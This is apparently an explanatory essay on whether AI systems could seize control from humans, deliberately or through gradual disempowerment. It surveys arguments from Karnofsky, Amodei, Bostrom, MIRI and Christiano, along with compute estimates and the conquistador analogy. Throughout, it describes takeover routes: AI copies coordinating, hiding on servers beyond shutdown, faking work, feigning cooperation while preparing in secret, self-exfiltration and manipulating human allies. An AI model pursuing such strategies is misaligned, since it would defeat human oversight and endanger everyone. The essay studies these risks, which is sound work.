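# Could AI systems take over from humans, by choice or without trying?

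## What taking over means, and which AI systems the question concerns

An AI takeover is a lasting state in which AI systems, rather than humans, decide what happens on a large scale, and humans cannot reverse it. Samuel Butler explored the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and the early computing figures Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines that people could no longer control. Two questions matter today. The first is whether AI systems with the abilities of a large datacenter full of expert workers could seize control if they tried. The second is whether they would gain control without trying, because companies, governments and ordinary people keep handing them more of the work.

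AI systems could take over by two routes. A *deliberate takeover* is one that AI systems aim at and carry out. *Gradual disempowerment* is a loss of human influence that comes about as AI replaces people in one role after another, with no AI aiming at it. It becomes a takeover if it goes so far that people cannot take the roles back. Someone can think one route is possible and reject the other. They may think that armies and off switches would defeat any AI revolt and still expect humans to end up with no say, since those defenses aren't used when a bank replaces its loan officers. Someone else may think that AI systems would win a fight but see no danger in an economy full of AI so long as the systems behave. Hacking skill and coordination among AI systems are relevant to whether a deliberate takeover could happen, while wages, ownership and votes are relevant to gradual disempowerment.

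### What counts as a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a plain definition in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported it. Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do on Earth now, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would get no further than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He counted Donald Trump among the people who would fail, and that detail matters, because a president can halt the US military today by giving an order. After a takeover nobody would hold an office like that. (Christiano thinks this "something like a coin flip" within three years if development runs at full speed.)

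AI takeover and human extinction are distinct but connected. Christiano expects that many people might well die during or soon after a takeover, but he counts the end of human self-determination as a disaster even if everyone lives. The worry about takeover therefore remains even if AI systems would have no reason to kill us. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) points out that a world run by AI systems that do not care about people would lack one current safeguard against extinction, which is that many of those who make the big decisions want humanity to continue. He adds that extinction would almost certainly end human influence, unless people left behind a plan that AI systems went on to carry out.

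Smaller losses of control also fall short of a takeover, but the term "loss of control" has no settled definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) searched the AI literature and then fields such as aviation and nuclear power for a definition that policymakers could use, and found none. They propose grading cases by degree instead. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control itself as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control comes in degrees, and one group can have it while another has lost it. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, an AI system that only disrupted the food supply would take away a good deal of human control without taking charge of anything.

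Humans and machines can share control. In a takeover, AI systems make decisions large enough to set the direction of society, and humans cannot undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control more broadly than takeover, because it includes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly as well as those in which it would be impossible.

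It is also not a takeover when people seize power with AI's help. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists this as a separate danger, in which a dictator or a rogue company might use obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else. Most of humanity would lose its power, but some humans would still be making the decisions. The distinction could become less clear if a ruler's soldiers, police and advisers were all AI systems, because the ruler would stay in power only as long as they obeyed.

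### Three ways to be disempowered

"Disempowerment" is also too coarse a word, because people can lose one kind of power and keep another. Bales separates three forms.

*Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but it is legitimate because they consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach does not dominate them. Some philosophers hold that the ability to control someone is domination even if nobody uses it. Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems do use it.

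*Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build a decent life, in which they can get food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find meaningful.

*Disenfranchisement* means that humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The term applies whether that influence would otherwise have come through elections or from a single tyrant.

A takeover, as defined above, is disenfranchisement that humans cannot undo. It need not incapacitate them. People could be healthy, rich and busy and still have no part in deciding the world's future, and much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about how bad that would be.

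Bales also finds a gap in the quick argument that if AI systems gain power, humans must lose it. Someone can often gain power *to* do things without anyone losing out, which is never true of power *over* someone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients are better off too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to seek power *to* do things. Humans would be disempowered only if something further happened. For instance, the AI systems might take resources that people need, or use their new abilities to control people or to remake the world in ways that suit people badly. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require an extremely large gain in AI power, and in 2024 he called the case for expecting such a gain speculative.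 That judgment carries less weight now because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the gap in the argument remains.

### Could and would

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) split the fear of rogue AI into two claims. Superintelligent AI agents might be able to disempower all humans permanently and against their will, and they might be motivated to do so. Carlsmith noted that many listeners doubt the first claim, and he asked them to separate those doubts from the question of what AI systems would do if they had that ability. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, likewise treats "is capable of disempowering humanity" and "tries to" as separate premises.

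Bengio and colleagues add a factor that fits under neither heading, where the system is deployed. They consider how critical the setting is (a power grid or a help desk), what channels the system can act through, and what it has permission to do. Even a clever, ill-disposed customer service chatbot lacks opportunities that a system with access to cloud computing has.

The sections on deliberate takeover mostly assume that AI systems want control and ask whether they would get it, since this is the cleanest way to test their ability. The assumption is for the sake of argument and is not a prediction. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers power-seeking AI a real risk but denies that theory alone can show it to be inevitable or even probable. Gradual disempowerment requires no such assumption, because it does not depend on what AI systems want.

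### Active and passive loss of control

Governments tend to discuss all this as "loss of control", which Bengio and colleagues divide in two. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for example by concealing what they do, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people adopt AI so widely, and lean on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that their own control decays. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described the mechanism: the decisions that people delegate become too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee, or nobody has an incentive to try. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as the forces behind the delegation. (When this literature calls active loss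 of control "unintentional", it means that no human intended it. The AI may have.)

A deliberate takeover is the extreme case of active loss, and gradual disempowerment, if it runs to completion, is the extreme case of passive loss. Kulveit and co-authors give the fullest account of the passive case. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, they argue that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what humans want.

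Researchers have paid much more attention to active loss than to passive loss. In the 2026 report, active loss gets its own section, while passive loss gets a footnote and some related material on personal autonomy. The studies in that material are about individuals. In one, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In another, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These findings show that reliance on AI can weaken a skill or make people less vigilant, but Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that such effects could add up across a whole society.

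*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and co-authors, objects to calling every handover a loss. It points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI systems which shared our aims might make better decisions and even give people more effective control over their situation. In that case, refusing to hand over decisions could be a mistake. The objection seems right within limits, and it is a good reason to keep irreversibility in the definition of takeover. A patient who always follows a doctor's advice, for example, still has control as long as they can change doctors.

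### The AI systems in question

An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data and stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Training* sets the weights. The developer gives the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Running* a model means using the finished weights on a new task. A *copy* is one running instance, and many copies of the same model can run at once. *Compute* is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. An *agent* is a model with added software that lets it plan, remember and use tools such as a web browser.

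Training an AI model takes an enormous number of chips, and once training is over, the same chips can run many copies of the model. The slow work of training happens only once, while every human expert takes decades to raise and educate.

Amodei builds this into the most widely used description of the AI that the takeover debate is about, which he calls "powerful AI" and sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He specifies it as follows:

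- **Skill.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- **Tools.** It has everything a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and give people instructions or take them.
- **Autonomy.** It can go away and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
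- **No body.** It lives on computers, but through them it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment.
- **Numbers and speed.** The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can take on unrelated tasks or collaborate.

A million copies of an AI system, each running at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people. In a thought experiment, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and he judges that they would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. His figures for speed vary. He specifies AI that runs at 10 to 100 times human speed, but the thought experiment says "hundreds of times" and, a line later, gives the country ten mental steps for each of ours. The calculation above uses ten because it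 is the cautious figure. Amodei also concedes that the physical world and slow software may limit the copies however fast they think.

Amodei's description falls between two levels of ability that people in this debate often treat as the same. *Expert-level AI* can do any work that a skilled professional could do from a computer, about as well as that person. This is a lower bar than Amodei's, and the AI's strength would have to come mainly from numbers and speed. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Christiano means this kind of AI when he describes, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), systems that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

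As of December 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They do not yet match skilled professionals at every task that can be done on a computer, and researchers disagree about how soon they will.

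The debate has four main positions, and they answer the two questions differently.

| Position | Could AI systems seize control if they tried? | Would control pass to them anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Many expert-level AIs could seize control | Yes. Numbers, speed and coordination would be enough, without superhuman intelligence. | Leaves this open. |
| A more intelligent AI would need no advantage in numbers | Yes. A superintelligence could outwit any human opposition, even with few copies. | Leaves this open; a deliberate takeover could come first. |
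| AI would take over without trying | Does not need an answer. | Yes. People lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. |
| Humans would stay in charge | No. AI systems depend on a physical world that people run, and people would have other AI systems on their side. | No. People would keep ownership, votes and the final say. |

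## The case that many expert-level AIs could seize control

In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems about as capable as skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Many other arguments about AI takeover start from a machine far cleverer than any human. He used "defeat" to mean that the AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He asked readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation with only an internet connection. He thought that if this would worry us, the same number of AI systems should too.

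### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky doesn't number his steps, but they amount to five premises:

1. Human-level skill: developers build an AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Numbers: running the system costs far less than training it, so whoever trains it can run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. Growth: the copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their population could soon reach billions.
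4. Coordination: the copies act together against humans, including the copies that people turn to for help.
5. A base safe from shutdown: some copies get hold of property and servers that people cannot or will not switch off.

If all five hold, he concludes, the AI systems could build up enough money, technology and military equipment to overpower humanity.

The estimate of how many copies could run draws on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. Karnofsky supposed that such a system would arrive in about 2036, after a training run of 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. With as much compute as it used for training, the developer could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google,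 more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. One reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could raise that much money for a gamble could probably raise it again after the gamble succeeded.

The conclusion depends on coordination and the safe base. Skill and numbers get most of the attention, but they establish only that there would be a very large and able workforce. Without coordination, many of the copies would be working for the people under attack, so the total number of AI systems would be a poor measure of the attackers' strength. Even coordinated copies would need somewhere safe to run, because people could otherwise go after the servers, most of which sit in a few places. Karnofsky accepts this, yet these are the two premises he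 supports least. He stipulates coordination, asking the reader to imagine that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that conspire against them. He argues for the safe base in an appendix that he calls "necessarily speculative", in which AI systems win over human allies who hold property for them, or disguise what they are doing on a company's own servers. That is reasonable in an essay meant to show that defeat is possible, but it means that the essay's best-supported figure, the number of AI systems, does fairly little to support its conclusion.

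Karnofsky thinks that even a handful of copies of a human-level AI could be dangerous. If governments confined such AI to a small fraction of the world's computing power, anyone could still rent the rest, and one escaped copy could earn money, rent servers and multiply. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The argument still depends on the escaped copy finding somewhere to run unnoticed.

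### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei imagines a country of 50 million AI geniuses and gives it a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world. It has fewer copies than Karnofsky's scenario, but each is more capable. At ten times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 500 million people, more than Karnofsky's 300 million.

Amodei imagines the geniuses dividing their efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft, and says they could take control by military means or through influence. He argues that people had good reason to fear that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, and that a country of such geniuses would be smarter and more capable than either. He briefly addresses the objection that AI systems lack bodies, then turns to what he considers the key question, whether they would choose to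 take control. His argument here is mostly an appeal to intuition, and the essay offers little to readers who don't share it. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had upset the cybersecurity world, Amodei wrote that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

Some critics think the picture is too mild. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei implicitly assumes progress mostly ends at geniuses in a datacenter. A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong similarly asked why we should worry about exactly a country's worth of geniuses when 50 trillion "supergeniuses" in the asteroid belt would make humanity insignificant. Another reader answered that there will most likely be millions before there are trillions, and that if we lose control at the earlier stage, the later one makes no difference to us. That reply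 seems right unless AI improves itself so fast that it skips the country-sized stage.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's 300 million was a guess about 2036. The same sum with figures closer to today's gives a much smaller answer. The formula is:

copies for a year = training compute ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second × seconds in a year)

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of a word. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, uses 2×10¹¹ operations per token and produces ten tokens a second, the developer could run about 1.6 million copies for a year (3.15×10⁷ seconds) with as many operations as training took.

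These inputs are illustrative but roughly realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. The group's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses between 1×10¹¹ and 6×10¹¹ operations per token. Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, which Epoch puts at 380 words a minute, or a little over eight tokens a second.

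The result is about 200 times smaller than Karnofsky's. Training compute is 10,000 times smaller, at 10²⁶ operations against 10³⁰. This is partly offset because running each copy takes a fiftieth of the compute, at 2×10¹² operations a second against 10¹⁴, as language models need much less than Karnofsky's brain-based figure. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10³⁰ operations roughly five years after Grok 4, although the models might by then need more compute to run.

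Here is what happens to the 1.6 million when one input changes tenfold and the others stay put:

| Input | Illustrative value | Copies if the input is ten times smaller | Copies if the input is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 | 16 million |
| Operations per token | 2×10¹¹ | 16 million | 160,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 10 | 16 million | 160,000 |

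Running the copies faster means running fewer of them, so the total amount of thinking stays the same. The other two inputs do change the total. If each were off by a factor of ten and both errors pushed the count in the same direction, there could be as few as 16,000 copies or as many as 160 million.

The formula spreads the training compute over a full year, but a developer that trained its model in three months could run over six million copies at once on the same chips, for as long as it kept them. There could also be fewer copies than the formula predicts, because chips often run models far below their peak speed. Epoch assumed that OpenAI got only 5–30% of the peak.

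One copy doesn't necessarily do the work of one person. It can run day and night, about four times the hours of someone on a 40-hour week, but it may need far more words than a person to get something done. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which would take from about three hours to more than a day at ten tokens a second. By that measure, 1.6 million copies would do the work of between 170,000 and 1.7 million people on eight-hour days. Each copy could run faster, but then fewer could run at once.

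Epoch estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could then do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It based this on token counts from software tasks and a comparison with the speed of human thought. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, also from Epoch, the world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, which is 33 times as many. Scaling the estimate up to all of those chips gives about 230 million digital workers, or some 700 million copies running at ten tokens a second. The interval scales too, from 13 million workers to 10 billion, so the central estimate is very uncertain.

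Still, 230 million is close to 5% of the world's working-age population, the bottom of Karnofsky's range. But he was describing what one developer could do, and this count includes every AI chip on Earth, with none left for training or anything else. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the total.

Other estimates are much lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal website, estimates 6.8 million AI employees worldwide in early 2026. Part of the gap arises because one of its three methods divides AI companies' revenue by the price of an AI employee. That measures what customers pay for now, which may be well below what the chips could do. It also assumes that each AI employee produces about 100 tokens a second during working hours. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculated that existing chips could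 replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if language models could do every white-collar task.

These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Existing chips could probably run at least several million digital workers, and quite possibly hundreds of millions.

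On Epoch's conversion, the 50 million workers in Amodei's country would take the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s at human speed, or 34 million at ten times human speed. The larger figure is twice what the world had running at the end of 2025, though the world may be close to it now. A single datacenter has far less computing power than that, so it could not run the whole country at that speed unless models come to need much less compute, as some forecasters expect. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. That would equal the thinking of 50 million people, but it depends on large gains in efficiency before then.

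### From numbers to victory

Even if the numbers are right, having 50 million people or more has never enabled a country to conquer the world. Amodei's own examples, Germany and the Soviet Union, both had more than 50 million people, and other countries defeated Germany and contained the Soviet Union. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be fewer than the population of the United States. He concludes only that numbers and human-level skill would give us "a civilization-level problem", which is a much weaker claim than the title of his essay.

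Defenders of the argument reply that the copies would be fast, would all be experts, and would already be inside the institutions they meant to capture.

Speed is an advantage in planning. At ten times human speed, a group of AI systems would have ten days to think for every day its opponents had, and could work through each likely response before anyone made it. The advantage shrinks whenever a plan has to wait for a delivery, a factory or a person's reply. Running faster also means running fewer copies, since a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many at ten times the speed.

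The point about skill is stronger. In a country of 50 million, many people are children or retired, and few of the rest are scientists, engineers or strategists, whereas every AI copy would be as good as the best one. The copies could also pool what they learned on the job, as Epoch notes, and so pick up missing skills much faster than people do. The relevant comparison may therefore be with the number of human experts in a particular field. Epoch puts the staff of the frontier AI companies at something like 10,000, so 7 million digital workers would outnumber them 700 to one. Karnofsky similarly imagines AI systems greatly outnumbering the people who work on cybersecurity. If control of the world depended on a few such fields, AI systems could be a small minority overall and still have an overwhelming majority in those fields. But the copies would also share blind spots, so a method that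 caught one lying, or a trick that fooled it, would probably work on the rest.

Karnofsky expects people to put AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, including in senior decision-making and perhaps in charge of robots and weapons. If those systems tried to seize control, it would be more like a coup than an invasion, because they would already be inside. Small groups have often taken over countries from within because they already held the right posts and enough other people followed their orders. The fact that no country has conquered the world is therefore much weaker evidence that AI systems couldn't take over.

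It also makes the number of copies less relevant, because a coup depends on which posts the plotters hold. A hundred copies with authority over something vital could matter more than a million that answer customer emails. The citizens of a country can also decide to spend their time on a war, whereas copies work on whatever the owners of the chips assign. A conspiracy would have to divert computing power from paid work without anyone noticing that the work wasn't getting done. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could fake the outward signs of working for the company, but this would require sustained deception, and having many copies doesn't obviously make that easier.

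The numbers support the claim that expert-level AI systems could compete for control on the scale of a great power, but not that they would win.

### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks people overrate the importance of size. In an essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he points to three Iberian commanders of the early sixteenth century who conquered large regions with tiny forces.

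Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost the capital in an uprising, and retook it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor, who had come to meet him under a promise of peace. The Spanish took another 40 years to gain full control. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons.

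Kokotajlo does not think weapons explain all this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the missing factor was the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the invaders had picked up from decades of similar expeditions. If he is right, an AI system would need only a modest edge of the same sort, and no miraculous technology.

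Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on the essay that disease was the main cause. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor and then his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Within years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Barnett thought that any lesson for AI was more about pandemics than about cunning.

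Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, that smallpox struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and found his most important allies, and that even a loss of 90% would have left the Spaniards hugely outnumbered. Barnett replied that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, and that a society that has lost nine people in ten has less than a tenth of its former strength, because its chain of command has gone. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting the essay's claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but removed it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

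Barnett has the stronger argument about disease in Peru. The Mexican case is less clear, and Afonso's conquests are a real exception, though a smaller achievement. Local allies seem to have mattered more than either Barnett or Kokotajlo allows. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 native warriors, so roughly 99% of his army was local. This was largely a war between Mesoamerican peoples, many of whom resented Aztec rule, and the Spaniards took power at the end of it and then betrayed their allies. Kokotajlo accepts these facts and suggests we might picture one human faction with AI advisers defeating another, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers, instead of humans fighting robots.

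That is a plausible way for AI systems to gain power, but it gives little support to the argument from numbers. If 168 men could bring down the Inca government, headcount did not decide the outcome, and the precedent fits a few shrewd AI systems at least as well as millions of ordinary experts. The precedent is weakest on the safe base, because neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could reach Spain, where the ships, weapons and reinforcements came from, while AI systems would start out on chips that their opponents built, own and supply with electricity.

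## The case that a more intelligent AI would need no advantage in numbers

If 168 men could bring down an empire, the number of soldiers, or of AI copies, may be a poor guide to who would win. Some people who worry about AI takeover think a single system could take control of the world if it were intelligent enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

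### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom describes three ways a machine could out-think people. It could think the same thoughts faster, be a large group of minds working together, or think better. The argument from millions of copies relies mostly on speed and numbers, while this one relies on better thinking. A thousand chimpanzees can't do algebra between them, however long they have, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

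He lists six tasks that matter in a struggle for power, and says that an AI has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them:

- improving AI systems, including itself
- planning, and overcoming intelligent opposition
- persuading and manipulating people
- hacking
- inventing technology, including weapons
- making money

An AI with the first superpower could use it to get the other five. It might start out bad at politics, for example, and redesign itself to be good at it. Bostrom imagines an AI that improves itself, prepares in secret while it seems cooperative, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it.

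By then it would have what he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Whether any one system gets that far ahead depends on how fast AI improves, for which Bostrom gives a rough formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work itself, each improvement also increases optimisation power. If the climb from human level to superintelligence takes a few weeks, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival will finish before the rival starts, but that lead means little if the climb takes thirty years.

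An AI that far exceeded everyone at planning, persuasion, hacking, weapons research and business would win almost by definition, so the list of superpowers proves less than it seems to. The argument depends on the claims that an AI could become that good and that it would do so before people or other AI systems could respond.

### Why MIRI expects us to lose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has spent two decades on the first of those claims. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human ability is not a natural stopping point. Evolution could not make our brains much bigger, because bigger heads would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. But an engineer can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster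 than neurons fire. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play better than any human, without seeing any human games.

This, along with AI's recent results in mathematics, is good evidence that AI can quickly surpass humans at a task. But in Go and mathematics, a learner can find out quickly and with certainty whether each attempt succeeded, which it can't do in politics. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go are a perfect simulation of the game, and nobody has a simulation of the US Congress that is nearly as accurate.

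Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, consider how a conflict between humans and a much smarter AI would go in "We'd Lose", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with an internet connection could soon get physical work done, since people do such work for pay and don't always ask who the client is. Their more important point is that a much smarter opponent would use methods we couldn't recognise even while watching them. An Aztec who saw a Spanish ship arrive could count the men on board, but had no reason to expect sticks that kill at a distance. Similarly, a craftsman a thousand years ago who was given the design of a refrigerator might build it correctly and still be astonished that it got cold, because nobody then knew how a gas behaves when it expands. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most surprises in the fields we understand least,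 such as biology and our own minds.

The examples show that we can't judge what a superintelligence could do by listing the attacks we can think of. They are weaker evidence that thinking alone would be enough. Guns like those Cortés brought, and refrigerators, came out of centuries of experiments and workshops involving a great many people, so they may be better evidence of what a larger civilisation can do than of what a cleverer individual can.

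Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has a simpler argument. He told an audience in Toronto that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and he compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He is talking about a much larger gap in intelligence than the one between the cleverest people and those who run the world now. Nobody has seen a gap that large between two sides that can both talk, plan and read each other's messages. It is therefore a weak reply to say that the cleverest people aren't in charge today. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not end up in charge of it, but they were only somewhat cleverer than the generals and politicians they worked for.

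### Christiano's scenario

Christiano's recent warnings matter partly because he is an industry insider who led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit foundation in September 2026, though he gave Patel his views as a private citizen. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that once AI can do all of the research needed to improve AI, each improvement makes the researchers better and more numerous. He thinks these AI systems could make more progress in algorithms in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He believes the result would be superintelligence. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano guesses that this will take between several months and several years.

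The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports a scenario Christiano described, in which a group of rogue AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and then overthrow the US government. Christiano expects the struggle to confuse the people living through it. In one of his Toronto lectures, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that AI systems could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took drastic steps to shut the systems down, a person on the street might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or the tech companies.

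The argument that a more intelligent AI would need no advantage in numbers still involves billions of copies, but they are a result of its intelligence. A system that can take over a company and its servers can also run itself on them. This makes the argument harder to separate from the argument from numbers than it first appears, since a superintelligence with only a handful of copies would be unusual and probably wouldn't stay that way for long. The difference still matters for anyone who hopes to stay safe by limiting how many copies run, because a clever enough system might get round the limit.

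Patel reports that Christiano thinks even an AI trained entirely in a datacenter could outmatch people. Such an AI might be superb at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but too naive about generals and voters to know how to overthrow a government. Engineers call a version of this problem the "sim-to-real gap", in which a robot that walks perfectly in simulation may fall over on a real floor. A large part of the reason an AI could overcome this problem is that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. It wouldn't need to start out as an expert politician if it could become one on the job, faster than people do.

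That is plausible for a superintelligence, but today's models mostly lack this ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says that current models are less productive at work because they are missing basic learning abilities. Christiano's answer looks strong if companies solve that problem. Otherwise, they might build an AI that makes brilliant discoveries in a datacenter but repeatedly misjudges people outside it.

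### What Christiano's probabilities refer to

Christiano has given several probabilities, and people often mix them up. The table lists them with what each one covers.

| When | Figure | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | All things considered |
| November 2026 | Roughly 10% within a year | AI takeover | All things considered |
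| November 2026 | "Significantly more" than 10% within a year | AI takeover | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| November 2026 | Maybe 1 in 3 within a year | Someone builds superintelligence | Development stays on its current path and does not slow |
| November 2026 | About a coin flip | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
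| November 2026 | Maybe 20% within a year | Misaligned AI stops you living normally, because you are dead or enslaved or suffer collateral damage | Overall |

The 1 in 3 is the chance that the AI exists, not that it takes over. Patel describes this AI as "powerful enough to overthrow the government". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano himself as saying that we urgently need to know whether AI that could do so is three, six or twelve months away. The 10% is approximate, since he said only that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The 20% figure, from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, is higher partly because it includes harm from AI that never takes over.

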